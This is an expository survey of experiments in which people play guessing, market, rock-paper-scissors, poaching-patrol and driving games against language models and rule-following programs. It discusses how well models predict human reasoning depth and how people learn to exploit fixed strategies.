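In February 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes gave the rules of the guessing game to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 and used one reply from each. Both models answered 50. Claude 2's reply presented 50 as a balance between going too high and too low, and GPT-3.5's reply confused the game with the centipede game. The students who expected these models to choose 0 were therefore badly wrong.

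They still won. If the models choose 50 and the student chooses *x*, the target is

$$T = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{50 + 50 + x}{3} = \frac{200 + 2x}{9}$$

A student who guesses a number *x* below 50 wins if the target is below (*x* + 50)/2, the halfway point between the student's guess and the models' guess of 50. The target is below that point for every *x* from 0 up to 50. If the student guesses 0, for example, the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 away from the student's guess and 27.8 away from the models' guess. If the student guesses 49, the target is 33.1, and the student is again closer.

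The students would have won with almost any belief, so winning could not have corrected their false one. They could look up the models' choices at the end, but a student who only checked their winnings would have had no reason to change their mind.

The mistake was harmless only because the group was small. Against four models that all choose 50, a student who chooses 0 brings the average down to 40 and the target to 26.7. That target is closer to 50 than to 0, so the student loses, whereas a guess of 30 would have won.

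### Other experiments with AI opponents

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 are now several generations old, and people's expectations of AI have probably changed since 2024. Some later evidence suggests that people reason more deeply when AI is involved. In another guessing-game experiment, Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, found that people overestimated AI when competing against participants who had AI guidance, and so used higher levels of reasoning. But those opponents were people with an AI adviser, and people may expect something different from a model that chooses alone.

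In a different game, Colonel Blotto, *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) found that people hardly changed their strategies when language models joined. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever sends more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. The 215 participants could submit a different strategy for each of three tournaments. One tournament had only human players, one added a single strategy from each of several popular language models, and one had as many strategies from models as from people.

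People also took all of the top ten places in every tournament. The winner of the first two tournaments sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states. This allocation wins five states and loses four against someone who sends 11 trips to each.

Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people based their choices more on the rules of the game than on their opponents. The prizes were mainly popular science books, so participants may also have had little reason to work out three separate strategies. Another possible explanation is that in the guessing game, the obvious response to a deeper reasoner is to choose a lower number. In Colonel Blotto, someone who expects the models to be clever still has to work out which states they will favour.

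### What a model's guess implies about people

Alekseenko and colleagues studied how language models guess about people. They gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the rules of 16 earlier guessing-game scenarios and a description of the opponents, then collected 50 guesses from each model for each scenario. The models guessed lower than people in most cases. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, while the Bonn students averaged 36.7.

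A press article about this work, HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, concludes that models overrate people's rationality and lose by playing "too smart". But a guess below the human average is weak evidence for this, because a player who predicts people perfectly will also guess below their average. The right comparison is with two-thirds of it:

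| | Bonn students | First-year economics students | Game theory conference audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average guess | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| **Two-thirds of that** | **24.5** | **19.5** | **12.7** |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

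The models erred in both directions. Against the Bonn students, all five guessed too low, though the two GPT models were only about two points off. Llama's guess would be right only if the students averaged about 4. Against the economics students, four of the five models guessed too high, as if they were underrating people. Against the conference audiences, three guessed too high and two too low.

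The models also ranked two groups' guesses in the wrong order. Every model guessed higher against the economics students than against the Bonn students, but the economics students had guessed lower.

These calculations assume that each guess is a best response to what the model predicts people will do. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the prompt also described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A low guess could therefore come from a prediction about the opponents or from an attempt to act like one of them, so the experiment cannot separate how many steps ahead the model thinks from how many it assumes people think.

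The models' guesses often changed a lot with the description of their opponents. Gemini's guesses averaged 24.9 when the opponents had low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 0.4 when they had high scores. GPT-4o mini's average changed much less, from 23.9 to 19.4. People with high scores do choose lower numbers, but a guess of 0.4 makes sense only if their choices average less than 1, and even game theory audiences averaged 19.

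The prompt's wording also affected the models' guesses. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against the Bonn students rose from 22.2 to 33.5, and Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. The exact numbers are therefore a poor basis for assigning a model a fixed depth of reasoning, although most of the differences between groups of opponents remained after the rewording.

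The models' written explanations also suggest why their guesses differed. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the explanations by type of reasoning. Claude took several steps and then stopped in 688 of 800 explanations, while Llama followed the argument to the equilibrium in 487 of 800. Llama's low guesses suggest that it often made no allowance for players who stop earlier. The models never mentioned in their 500 explanations for two-player games that 0 cannot lose there, so even those that reached 0 missed the simplest reason for choosing it.

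### Asking for a prediction instead of a move

Asking a model directly is a better way to find out what it predicts about people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including some from July 2026, on records from MobLab, a platform where people play economic games. In one task, the model read the rules of a game and made its own first move. In another, it saw what a particular person had done in other games and predicted that person's first move.

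The table shows how far the models' answers in the guessing game were from people's first guesses. The score is the average distance the guesses would have to move for the two distributions to match, so lower is better.

| Model | Making its own guess | Predicting people's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.7 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6 | 16.7 |

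The two GPT models came much closer to people when asked to predict them. A model that always chose 0 would get a score equal to people's average guess, so scores around 35 are what we would expect if the models nearly always chose 0 and people averaged about 35. If the models did choose this way, a developer who used their moves to predict people would conclude that everyone plays the equilibrium, even though the same models predict people more realistically when asked to.

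Part of the improvement could come from the extra information about each person. But Huang and colleagues also asked models to describe how a whole population would choose, without giving them any information about individuals. The models were far more accurate at this than at standing in for the population. Averaged over all the games in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 24.9 to 6.5, and Claude Opus 5's from 26.7 to 8.9. The best score anyone could expect is about 2, because samples of people vary by chance.

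Predicting individuals is still hard. Even the best models missed a person's first guess by about 20 points on average. The error fell to about 11 points when the models were given the person's earlier rounds of the same game. Guesses usually become more alike as a game goes on, which makes later rounds easier to predict, so not all of this improvement comes from learning about the person.

Huang and colleagues also had the models try to win the guessing game against recorded human guesses. The best models won 17% of sessions. Whether that is good depends on the size of the groups, since each of six equally good players would win about 17% of the time. GPT-5.4 answered 96% of questions from an economics olympiad correctly but won only 8% of sessions, while the older GPT-4.1 answered 78% correctly and won 17%. Knowing more economics evidently did not help GPT-5.4 judge how far other players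 would reason.

### One family of models in six sizes

Alekseenko and colleagues found some evidence in older Llama models that larger models reason more deeply. In the Bonn game, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), guessed 53 on average, while the largest, with 405 billion, guessed 18.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the idea on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo also varied the randomness of the models' answers, how much they were compressed, whether they had been trained to follow instructions, and how the prompt framed the game, which gave 360 combinations.

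In the guessing game, each model's answers clustered around one or two numbers, while people's guesses are spread over many. Adding randomness widened a cluster but did not produce the several separate groups that appear in human data. A planner that simulated a crowd by running one such model many times would expect people to be much more alike than they are. Stronger models' answers also vary too little, but the gap is smaller. The general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined most closely showed only 53 to 70% of the variation in people's answers.

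The guessing game provides only thin evidence for Teo's conclusion that larger models reason more deeply. Guesses fell steadily as models got larger, but only when two of the six sizes were left out. Guesses from the remaining four would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24.

The two exceptions also show that a model's depth of reasoning is hard to infer from its guess. The model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.9 in its most compressed form, which looks like equilibrium play, but 44.5 with less compression. The largest model answered 44.4 almost every time, which is less than one step of reasoning counting from 50. But 44.4 is also the highest number left after two rounds of ruling out numbers that are too high, so the model may have reasoned that way instead.

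### Contributions that do not fall

Teo's other game was a public goods game with ten rounds. Four players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor. Among the 96 people in St. Gallen whose data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 tokens over the whole game. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The only combinations in which contributions fell involved the model with 3 billion parameters, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round.

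Teo interprets this as a sign that the models pick a level of reasoning for a type of game and keep it, without revising their predictions as they see what others do. In a separate test, however, the largest model responded to other players. When Teo told it how much the others had contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, which is close to what many people do.

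The contributions may also have stayed flat because each group consisted of four copies of the same model with the same settings. If all four start at a similar level, their contributions can stay the same even though each copy responds to the others in every round. Human groups usually include some people who give less, and the rest then cut back. A better test would put a model in a group with people, or with programs that gradually contribute less.

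Teo's evidence about the end of the game is more convincing. A player who reasons backward from the last round has no incentive to contribute in it, and people do contribute somewhat less then. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing the same amount in nearly every test.

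These results come from a single family of models that newer versions have since replaced, and Teo compared them with published human data instead of testing new participants. The results probably do not extend to stronger models. In a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that Teo describes, 25 models played 38 games and did stop cooperating in the last round.

### Following a stated depth

Results from standard games differ on how deeply models reason. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* places them between level 0 and level 1 in the guessing game, below people. A 2024 study by Kader and Lee, using Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, found that models trained for reasoning took about three steps, while people took fewer than two.

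In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out that models have probably read about these games in training, so a good answer may come from memory. They therefore designed games with unfamiliar numbers in which nearly every level up to 10 has its own best choice. In one of them, five players sit in a ring, and each gets a bonus for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on one side, or a smaller bonus for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the other. The best choices from level 0 upwards are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on. A model that keeps subtracting 3 will go wrong at level 4.

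Zhang and Sarkar tested four models from 2026, and either told them how deeply the opponent reasoned or showed them 30 of the opponent's past choices. The opponents were simulated. The table shows how often the models made the choice exactly one level above the opponent's:

| Game | Told the opponent's depth | Shown past choices |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 game with new numbers | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
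| Auction in which everyone pays their bid | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Two players claim shares of a fixed total | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When told the opponent's depth, three of the models were right at least 71% of the time in every game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right only about half the time, mostly because it stopped one step short against deeper opponents. The individual steps were usually correct, and the errors came from taking the wrong number of them. So these models can reason to many different depths, and a single low guess in a familiar game is weak evidence about their capacity.

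Working out an opponent's depth from past behaviour was much harder in some games than in others. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable, because the simulated opponents made random mistakes, and the best reply to their mix of choices can differ from the reply that counted as correct. But the models made a clearer mistake with opponents who did not reason at all. In their written reasoning, the models predicted the opponent's choice correctly, but they then made a choice that was several steps too deep. A planner that makes the same mistake at a narrow door could correctly predict that a person will walk straight on and still fail to stop.

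### What people believe about the planner

A planner built on a language model also has to allow for what people believe about language models. Suppose it plays the two-thirds game with two students and only has data on how students play each other. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's data, students playing each other guess 29 on average. The planner's own guess counts for a third of the average, so the guess that would land on the target is four-sevenths of 29, or 16.6. But students who know they are facing models guess 23 on average, which lowers the best guess to 13.1.

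The planner cannot find this correction by examining its own reasoning. The students who chose 0 expected careful reasoning or cooperation from the models, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both answered 50. The students' choices depended on the models' reputation, and the same planner may have a different reputation with each person it meets. Someone who has just read that it is an advanced AI may reason several steps further than someone who thinks it is a simple program.

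## People playing repeatedly against programs with fixed rules

Someone playing against a program for the first time can judge it only by its reputation. After several games, they can also learn from what it does. If it follows a fixed rule, they may work out the rule and use it to win.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Suppose a program always expects the person to repeat their last move, and plays whatever beats that move. After the person plays rock, the program plays paper, so a person who has worked out the rule plays scissors. The program then expects scissors and plays rock, so the person plays paper:

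| Round | Program expects | Program plays | Person plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Any move | Rock | Depends on the program's move |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Person |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Person |
| 4 | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Person |
| 5 | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Person |

To keep winning, the person only has to play the move that their own last move would have beaten.

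Suppose the programmer now adds a step, so that the program assumes the person has worked out the old rule. After the person plays rock, it predicts scissors and plays rock. Anyone who keeps to the old sequence loses every round. But the program now always plays the person's last move, so a person who notices this can win every round again by playing rock, paper and scissors in that order. Two further steps would return the program to its first rule. If the program stays at its new depth, deeper reasoning helps it only until the person works out the new rule.

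### Five programs in a market

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people find such weaknesses when nobody tells them the rule. Each person ran a firm that competed with one other firm, run by a program, for 40 rounds. In each round, both firms chose how much to produce. The price was 109 minus their total output, but never below 0, and each unit cost 1 to make. While the price is above 0, a firm that produces *q* when its rival produces *r* earns

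$$(108 - q - r) \times q$$

Both firms make the same profit on each unit, so the one that produces more earns more, unless the price falls below cost. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296 per round.

The experiment had 681 participants, 631 of them on the internet and 50 in a laboratory in Bonn. Many played again, adding 580 repeat games. The laboratory players earned about €10 each, while the internet players competed only for a place on a list of high scores. Everyone knew their opponent was a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which of five rules it followed. The programs' choices included some randomness, which made the rules harder to spot.

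The outputs in this table are averages for internet players who could see all previous rounds. The profits are for people playing their first game.

| Rule | What the program does | People's output | Program's output | People's profit per round | Who earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Makes the best response to the person's last output | 52.0 | 27.8 | Slightly below 1,296 | People |
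| Fictitious play | Makes the best response to the person's whole record of outputs | 46.1 | 31.9 | Slightly below 1,296 | People |
| Trial and error | Changes its output by 4, and reverses direction if its profit falls | 49.0 | 32.1 | Slightly below 1,296 | People |
| Reinforcement | Favours outputs close to those that have earned the most so far | 47.5 | 35.7 | Lower than for the first three rules | People |
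| Imitation | Copies whichever firm's output earned more in the last round | 46.4 | 48.4 | Less than half as much as for the first three rules | Program |

In repeat games, people earned more than 1,296 on average against the best response and fictitious play programs. Fictitious play was the most successful of the five programs, and its profit settled at just over 1,000 per round.

### Teaching a program to retreat

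People could beat most of the programs by strategic teaching, which means acting now so as to change what an opponent will do later, to one's own advantage. Suppose a person and the best-response program are both producing 36, and the person raises their output to 54:

| | Person produces | Program produces | Person earns | Program earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
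| First round at 54 | 54 | 36 | 972 | 648 |
| Every later round | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |

The person loses 324 in the first round because the extra output lowers the price. The program then responds to the person's output of 54 by cutting its own to 27, and the person earns 162 more per round than before the increase. Two of these rounds make up for the initial loss, and each later round adds to the person's net gain.

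The person also has to forgo a higher short-term profit. When the program produces 27, the most profitable output for a single round is about 40, which would earn 1,640. But the program would respond to 40 by raising its output to 34, and someone who chose the best response in every round would gradually return to the equilibrium. A model that assumes people always choose the best response to the program's last move would therefore fail to predict strategic teaching.

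The most successful player against this program produced 55 in all 40 rounds. Another discovered a more profitable cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42, and left two comments over three games, "tried to trick him" and "tricked him". Producing 108 floods the market and loses the player 108, but the program's best response is to produce nothing in the next round. The player then earns 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638 as the program gradually resumes production, and floods the market again. This cycle averages 1,520 per round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle.

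Fictitious play took longer to teach, because one high output has little effect on a program that responds to the person's whole record. People's profits against it rose gradually, whereas they gained an advantage over best response almost at once.

Only 19% of first-time players against the best-response program stuck to the simplest form of teaching, producing at least 50 in nearly every round, though this rose to 32% in repeat games. To test for less obvious forms, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who always knew the program's next output and made the best response to it, but ignored the effect on later rounds. In repeat games, people earned more than this simulated player against the best-response, trial-and-error and reinforcement programs. Since they knew far less about the program's next output, they most likely did so by influencing its later choices. However, most of these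 players had chosen to come back, and may have been keener or better at the game than the rest.

The highest profits came partly from luck. Nine of the top ten players faced the reinforcement program, which sometimes got stuck at a low output. Against the top player, its output stayed around 10, and the player's profit averaged 2,117 per round.

### Why imitation was hard to exploit

The imitation program reacts to a high output in the opposite way. If both firms produce 36 and the person moves to 54, the person earns 972 and the program 648. The program then copies the more profitable output, 54. The price falls to 1, the cost of a unit, and neither firm earns anything.

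The person cannot easily get the program to lower its output again. If they cut their own output to 27, they earn 729 while the program, still producing 54, earns 1,458. Because its own output earned more, the program keeps it. In 16% of repeat games against imitation, people started with low outputs, perhaps hoping that the program would copy them, but this cannot work while the firm with the higher output earns more.

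Both sides' profits therefore fell during the game, and even the best players never averaged 1,296. The program finished slightly ahead of people but still earned little. A program that produced 36 in every round would also have been impossible to teach, but the person's best choice would then have been 36, which earns both firms 1,296.

Imitation succeeded because of the structure of the market game. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), three members of the same team, proved in *Unbeatable imitation* that an opponent can take unlimited amounts from an imitator only in games where the difference between the players' payoffs works as it does in rock-paper-scissors. In that game, a person who has just won with rock knows that the imitator will play rock next, so they can win with paper, then scissors, and so on in every round.

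### People push programs harder than they push each other

Dürsch and colleagues compare their results with a similar market experiment that had only human players. People in that experiment produced 9% less than the equilibrium amount, while people playing against the programs produced 33% more than the equilibrium amount. People may have thought it unfair to push another person out of the market, expected a person to retaliate, or believed a program would be easier to fool.

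Part of the gap arose because the internet players were not paid. The laboratory players, who earned money for their profits, produced only 17% more than the equilibrium amount. Another group in the same laboratory received a fixed €10 and produced about as much as the internet players. The 17% is therefore the better guide to situations with real stakes. It still suggests that a planner trained only on how people treat each other will underestimate how aggressively they play against a program, and such a planner may also underestimate how aggressively drivers behave toward an autonomous car.

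### Meeting the same program in a new game

In the market game, people needed to learn only how one program reacted in one setting. Guennouni and Speekenbrink (2022) tested whether people can learn how a program reasons and use that knowledge in another game. Each of 52 people played 50 rounds of three games against the same program. The first was rock-paper-scissors, and the second was the same game with the moves renamed fire, water and grass. In the third, both players chose a number from 1 to 5, and a player won by choosing exactly one more than the opponent, or by choosing 1 when the opponent chose 5.

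Some people played against a level-1 program, which used the rule from the start of this section and predicted that the person would repeat their last move. Others played against a level-2 program, which assumed that the person expected it to repeat its own last move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the level-2 program had just played rock, it predicted that the person would play paper, so it played scissors. A person can beat it in this game by copying its last move. Both programs moved at random 10% of the time.

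The table shows people's average score per round, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Someone who knew the program's rule would average about 0.9.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Fire-water-grass | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rounds 2 to 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

People clearly exploited the programs, but they won only a third to a half of what was available. They were already ahead in the first few rounds of the second and third games, so something they had learned earlier was still helping them.

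They may simply have carried over a trick from rock-paper-scissors. Copying the level-2 program's last move works just as well in fire-water-grass and requires no idea of how the program reasons. But copying fails in the numbers game. A level-2 program that has just played 3 predicts that the person will play 4, so it plays 5. The winning reply is 1, and copying the 3 only ties. The trick that beats the level-1 program at rock-paper-scissors also fails there. The early lead in the numbers game is therefore better evidence that people had learned something about the program's reasoning. But the lead was small, and everyone played the games in the same order, so general practice may explain part of it.

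In a second experiment, 50 people faced both programs in turn and could look back at earlier rounds. The third game was a penalty shootout, with the program as goalkeeper. People again did better than chance against both programs in the first rounds of the second and third games. This shows that they could cope with two different opponents. The shootout is a weaker test of what they had understood, though, because copying the level-2 program's last move also works there.

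People may often have been unable to tell which program they faced. In rock-paper-scissors, the two programs make the same move after any round that the person wins. If the person's scissors have just beaten paper, the level-1 program predicts scissors again and plays rock. The level-2 program predicts that the person will play what beats paper, which is also scissors, so it plays rock too. The programs' moves differ only after ties and losses, and someone who is winning has few of those.

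Guennouni and Speekenbrink also compared people's moves with several models of learning. In the early rounds of a new game, the best fit was usually a model in which people infer how deeply the opponent reasons and carry that estimate over from the previous game. Later in each game, a simpler model fit better, in which people repeat whatever has worked after similar rounds. So people seem to begin with reasoning and switch to habit once they have enough experience. A planner that observes only the later rounds could wrongly treat a person as someone who doesn't reason about the opponent, and then mispredict their moves when the situation changes.

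Not everyone learned. A model of purely random play best fit the second-largest group of participants over the whole experiment. People in the first experiment also did worse against the level-2 program than against the level-1 program, although both were equally predictable.

The programs in these experiments used the last move as the starting point for their levels of reasoning, but people may not. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* compares several possible starting points in nine versions of rock-paper-scissors. Participants predicted an unstrategic opponent's moves mainly from how often it had used each one, whether the opponent was human or artificial. A program that started from the last move would therefore model these participants incorrectly.

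### Poachers who respond to the patrol plan

A planner with a more elaborate human model can have the same weakness if the model leaves out how people react to results. Researchers found this problem about a decade ago in programs that plan patrols against poachers. These programs treat the task as a repeated security game. The defender sets the probability that each place is guarded. The attacker sees these probabilities, but not where the guards are, and then chooses a target.

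In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues recruited people online to play poachers in a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. Each player chose a cell for a snare after seeing its reward, the penalty for getting caught and the probability that a ranger would be there. The game had five rounds over about two weeks. The researchers tested each planning method on a new group of people, and an average of 38 people per group completed all five rounds.

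The basic human model gave each cell *i* a score *S* based on its ranger probability *x*, reward *R* and penalty *P*, and predicted that people would choose cells with higher scores more often:

$$S_i = \omega_1 x_i + \omega_2 R_i + \omega_3 P_i, \qquad \Pr(i) = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Once the planner had estimated the weights ω from earlier attacks, the model made the same prediction for the same map whether a person had just caught an animal or just met a ranger.

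The first estimates, based on data from 48 people, gave a positive weight to the probability of meeting a ranger, as if rangers attracted poachers. Kar and colleagues proved that the best plan under such a model always puts the rangers in the same cells, leaving the other cells permanently safe for poachers. They traced the error to the assumption that people perceive probabilities accurately. Players seemed to treat low and medium chances of meeting a ranger as lower than they were, and high chances as higher, so all the models in the main comparison included a correction for this.

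The players also reacted to their own results. After a successful attack, 75% chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Some of this difference may come from stable preferences, because people who like lightly guarded cells succeed more often and may choose them again anyway. But the rangers' positions also depended on chance, so the results probably influenced the next choice.

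The planners had no data before the first round, so they all began with maximin, a cautious plan that makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. They then fitted their models to the first round's attacks to make new plans. In the second round, all three planners with existing types of model did significantly worse than maximin. On one map, the defender's average result was −5.26 with the basic model and −0.18 with maximin. On another map, the basic model began to beat maximin in the third round but took all five rounds to make up its earlier losses, and the other two models never made up theirs. One of those two, which estimated separate weights for each attack, did worst of all. An existing wildlife protection program used a model of that type.

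The planners' main problem was the limited range of their data, more than the amount. Under the first plan, people saw only a narrow range of ranger probabilities, so the models had to extrapolate how people would respond to the rest, and the new plans relied on those estimates. A planner that fits its model to a single encounter has the same problem, because it has seen how people respond to only one of its strategies.

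Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, dealt with both problems. It counted the successes and failures for each type of cell and rated a type as more attractive to poachers if attacks there had succeeded. For types that people had not yet seen, it used the results from the five most similar ones. It also phased in these adjustments, from a quarter of their full strength after the first round to full strength after the fourth.

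SHARP did better than every other method in every round after the first. On the map where the basic model scored −5.26 in the second round, SHARP scored −0.10, only slightly better than maximin, so its main benefit at that stage was avoiding a large loss. A version that gave the adjustments for past results full weight from the start beat the basic model but did worse than the full version, so both making those adjustments and giving them less weight early on seem to have helped.

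### Later work on real poaching

The players were volunteers choosing cells on a screen, not poachers, and they saw a map of ranger probabilities, which real poachers don't. Kar's team later ran another experiment at a national park in Indonesia, in which wildlife security experts played, and SHARP again did best. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) took the idea of caution further by having the planner account for how uncertain each prediction was. It reports that such patrols detect 30% more snares on average.

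A year later, Xu, Perrault and colleagues, including staff of the Uganda Wildlife Authority, found evidence that real poachers respond to patrols (*Game Theory on the Ground*, 2020). More patrols in one area reduced poaching there in the next period, but the poachers then moved to neighbouring areas. A planner based only on where poachers had gone in the past would miss this move, even though its own patrols had caused it.

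### The price of playing safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can play so that no opponent can exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, it does this by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability. It then breaks even on average against any opponent, including someone who always plays rock, whom it could have beaten every round by playing paper.

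Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) built a test in which learning programs play repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past tournaments, some of them deliberately weak. A program that plays at random will break even with all 43, including the weakest. To do better, it has to look for patterns in its opponents' moves, but acting on a pattern makes its own moves predictable.

A program can also choose a point between the two extremes. For example, it might play at random 80% of the time and otherwise expect the person to repeat their last move. It would then win an average of 0.2 points per round against someone who always repeats, and lose 0.2 against someone who has worked out its rule. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, the program comes out ahead on average only if people who repeat their moves outnumber those who have worked out its rule. That condition is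 likely to become harder to meet as people gain experience. Kar and colleagues describe earlier methods, including some for poker, that set a limit on the possible loss and then exploit the opponent as far as the limit allows.

People often don't exploit a program's weaknesses. Guennouni and Speekenbrink cite a 2021 study by Brockbank and Vul in which pairs of people played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The players exploited simple links between an opponent's next move and the previous round, but not more complex patterns. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2002) found that two learning programs were more sensitive than people to an opponent's exploitable play, though the programs reacted too weakly to gain much from it. A complicated rule is therefore safer than a simple one, but people can still exploit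 it, as the player who found the four-round cycle in the market game did.

Outside zero-sum games, playing the equilibrium gives no such guarantee. A program that always produces 36 in the market game loses money whenever the person floods the market. Its only protection is that the person loses money too, and someone who wants to drive a rival out may accept that.

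## A simulated self-driving car that expects drivers to yield

People who play many games against the same program can learn its rule and exploit it, and drivers who keep meeting the same self-driving car may do the same. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simulated car that tries to make drivers slow down. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) added a planner that allows for drivers changing their behaviour, and tested it on another 20 people.

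### Planning as the leader

The original car treats every meeting as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower makes the best response to it. The car is the leader. For each manoeuvre it could make, it works out what the driver would do in response, and it picks the manoeuvre with the best outcome for itself:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(s^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big), \qquad \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H\big(s^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H\big)$$

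Here *s*⁰ is where the two cars start, **u**_R and **u**_H are the steering and acceleration of the self-driving car and the driver over the whole meeting, and *R*_R and *R*_H are their total rewards. The planner has to solve the formula on the right for every plan it considers on the left. At each moment, the rewards are

$$r_R = -v_H - 10 \cdot [\text{collision}], \qquad r_H = v_H - 10 \cdot [\text{off the road}] - 100 \cdot [\text{collision}]$$

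where *v*_H is the driver's speed and each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (The published formula subtracts 10 for being on the road, but participants earned points for staying on it, so this is presumably a misprint.) The car gains only by slowing the driver down. Its own journey counts for nothing, unlike a robotaxi's.

Suppose a driver is travelling at a speed of 10 and could slow to 4, and the car can stay in its lane or merge in front. In a single moment, the rewards are:

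| | Driver keeps going | Driver slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stays in its lane** | Car −10, driver 10 | Car −4, driver 4 |
| **Car merges** | Car −20, driver −90 | Car −4, driver 4 |

If the car merges, the driver does better by slowing down than by crashing. If the car stays in its lane, the driver keeps going. The planner therefore merges, expecting −4 instead of −10.

This gives the driver one step of reasoning, a best response to the car's plan. The planner assumes that the driver knows the plan in advance, although both act at once. It ignores that the driver may also reason about how the car will respond. If the driver is certain to keep going, the car gets −20 for merging and −10 for staying, so it should stay. A driver who can make the car expect this becomes the leader, the one whose plan the other responds to.

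The planner also doesn't learn from earlier encounters with a driver. After a driver has ignored ten merges, the planner predicts the same response to the eleventh as it did to the first.

### Thirty-six meetings with the same car

Sagheb and colleagues recruited 63 people online and 12 in person, and kept the 45 online and 10 in-person participants who showed they understood the procedure. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. A score on the screen rewarded them for moving forward, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

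The online participants watched an animation of the start of each meeting, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. The other participants drove in real time with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured their "lane progress", or how far along the road they got. The table compares the first meeting with the last.

| Setting | Online: did more people pass? | Simulator: did drivers get further? |
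|---|---|---|
| Highway | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | No clear change (p = 0.248) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| All three | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The online participants rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so passing could not become much more common. In the simulator, where drivers could also improve by passing sooner or faster, the roundabout produced the most consistent gain of the three settings.

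To keep gains in driving skill from affecting the results, the researchers had the in-person participants practise on empty roads until they reached expert-level scores. The online participants only chose from a menu, so driving skill can't explain their results. But no comparison group met an ordinary car that wasn't trying to slow them down, so some of the change may come from getting used to other traffic in the simulation rather than from learning about this car.

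### Why drivers stopped yielding

Sagheb and colleagues attribute this to drivers learning to anticipate the manoeuvre. Drivers in the simulator avoided the car, for example by changing lanes before it merged, while the online participants ignored it and tried to pass.

This explanation fits the drivers' behaviour but does not fully account for the planner's failure. The planner already assumes that the driver knows its plan, so a driver who has learned to foresee the merge should match its model better than a beginner does. Beginners may have slowed down more than necessary because the merge surprised them, then moved closer to the best response with practice. The published results compare drivers' early and late behaviour but don't compare either with the planner's predictions, so they don't show whether those predictions got worse or were too optimistic from the start.

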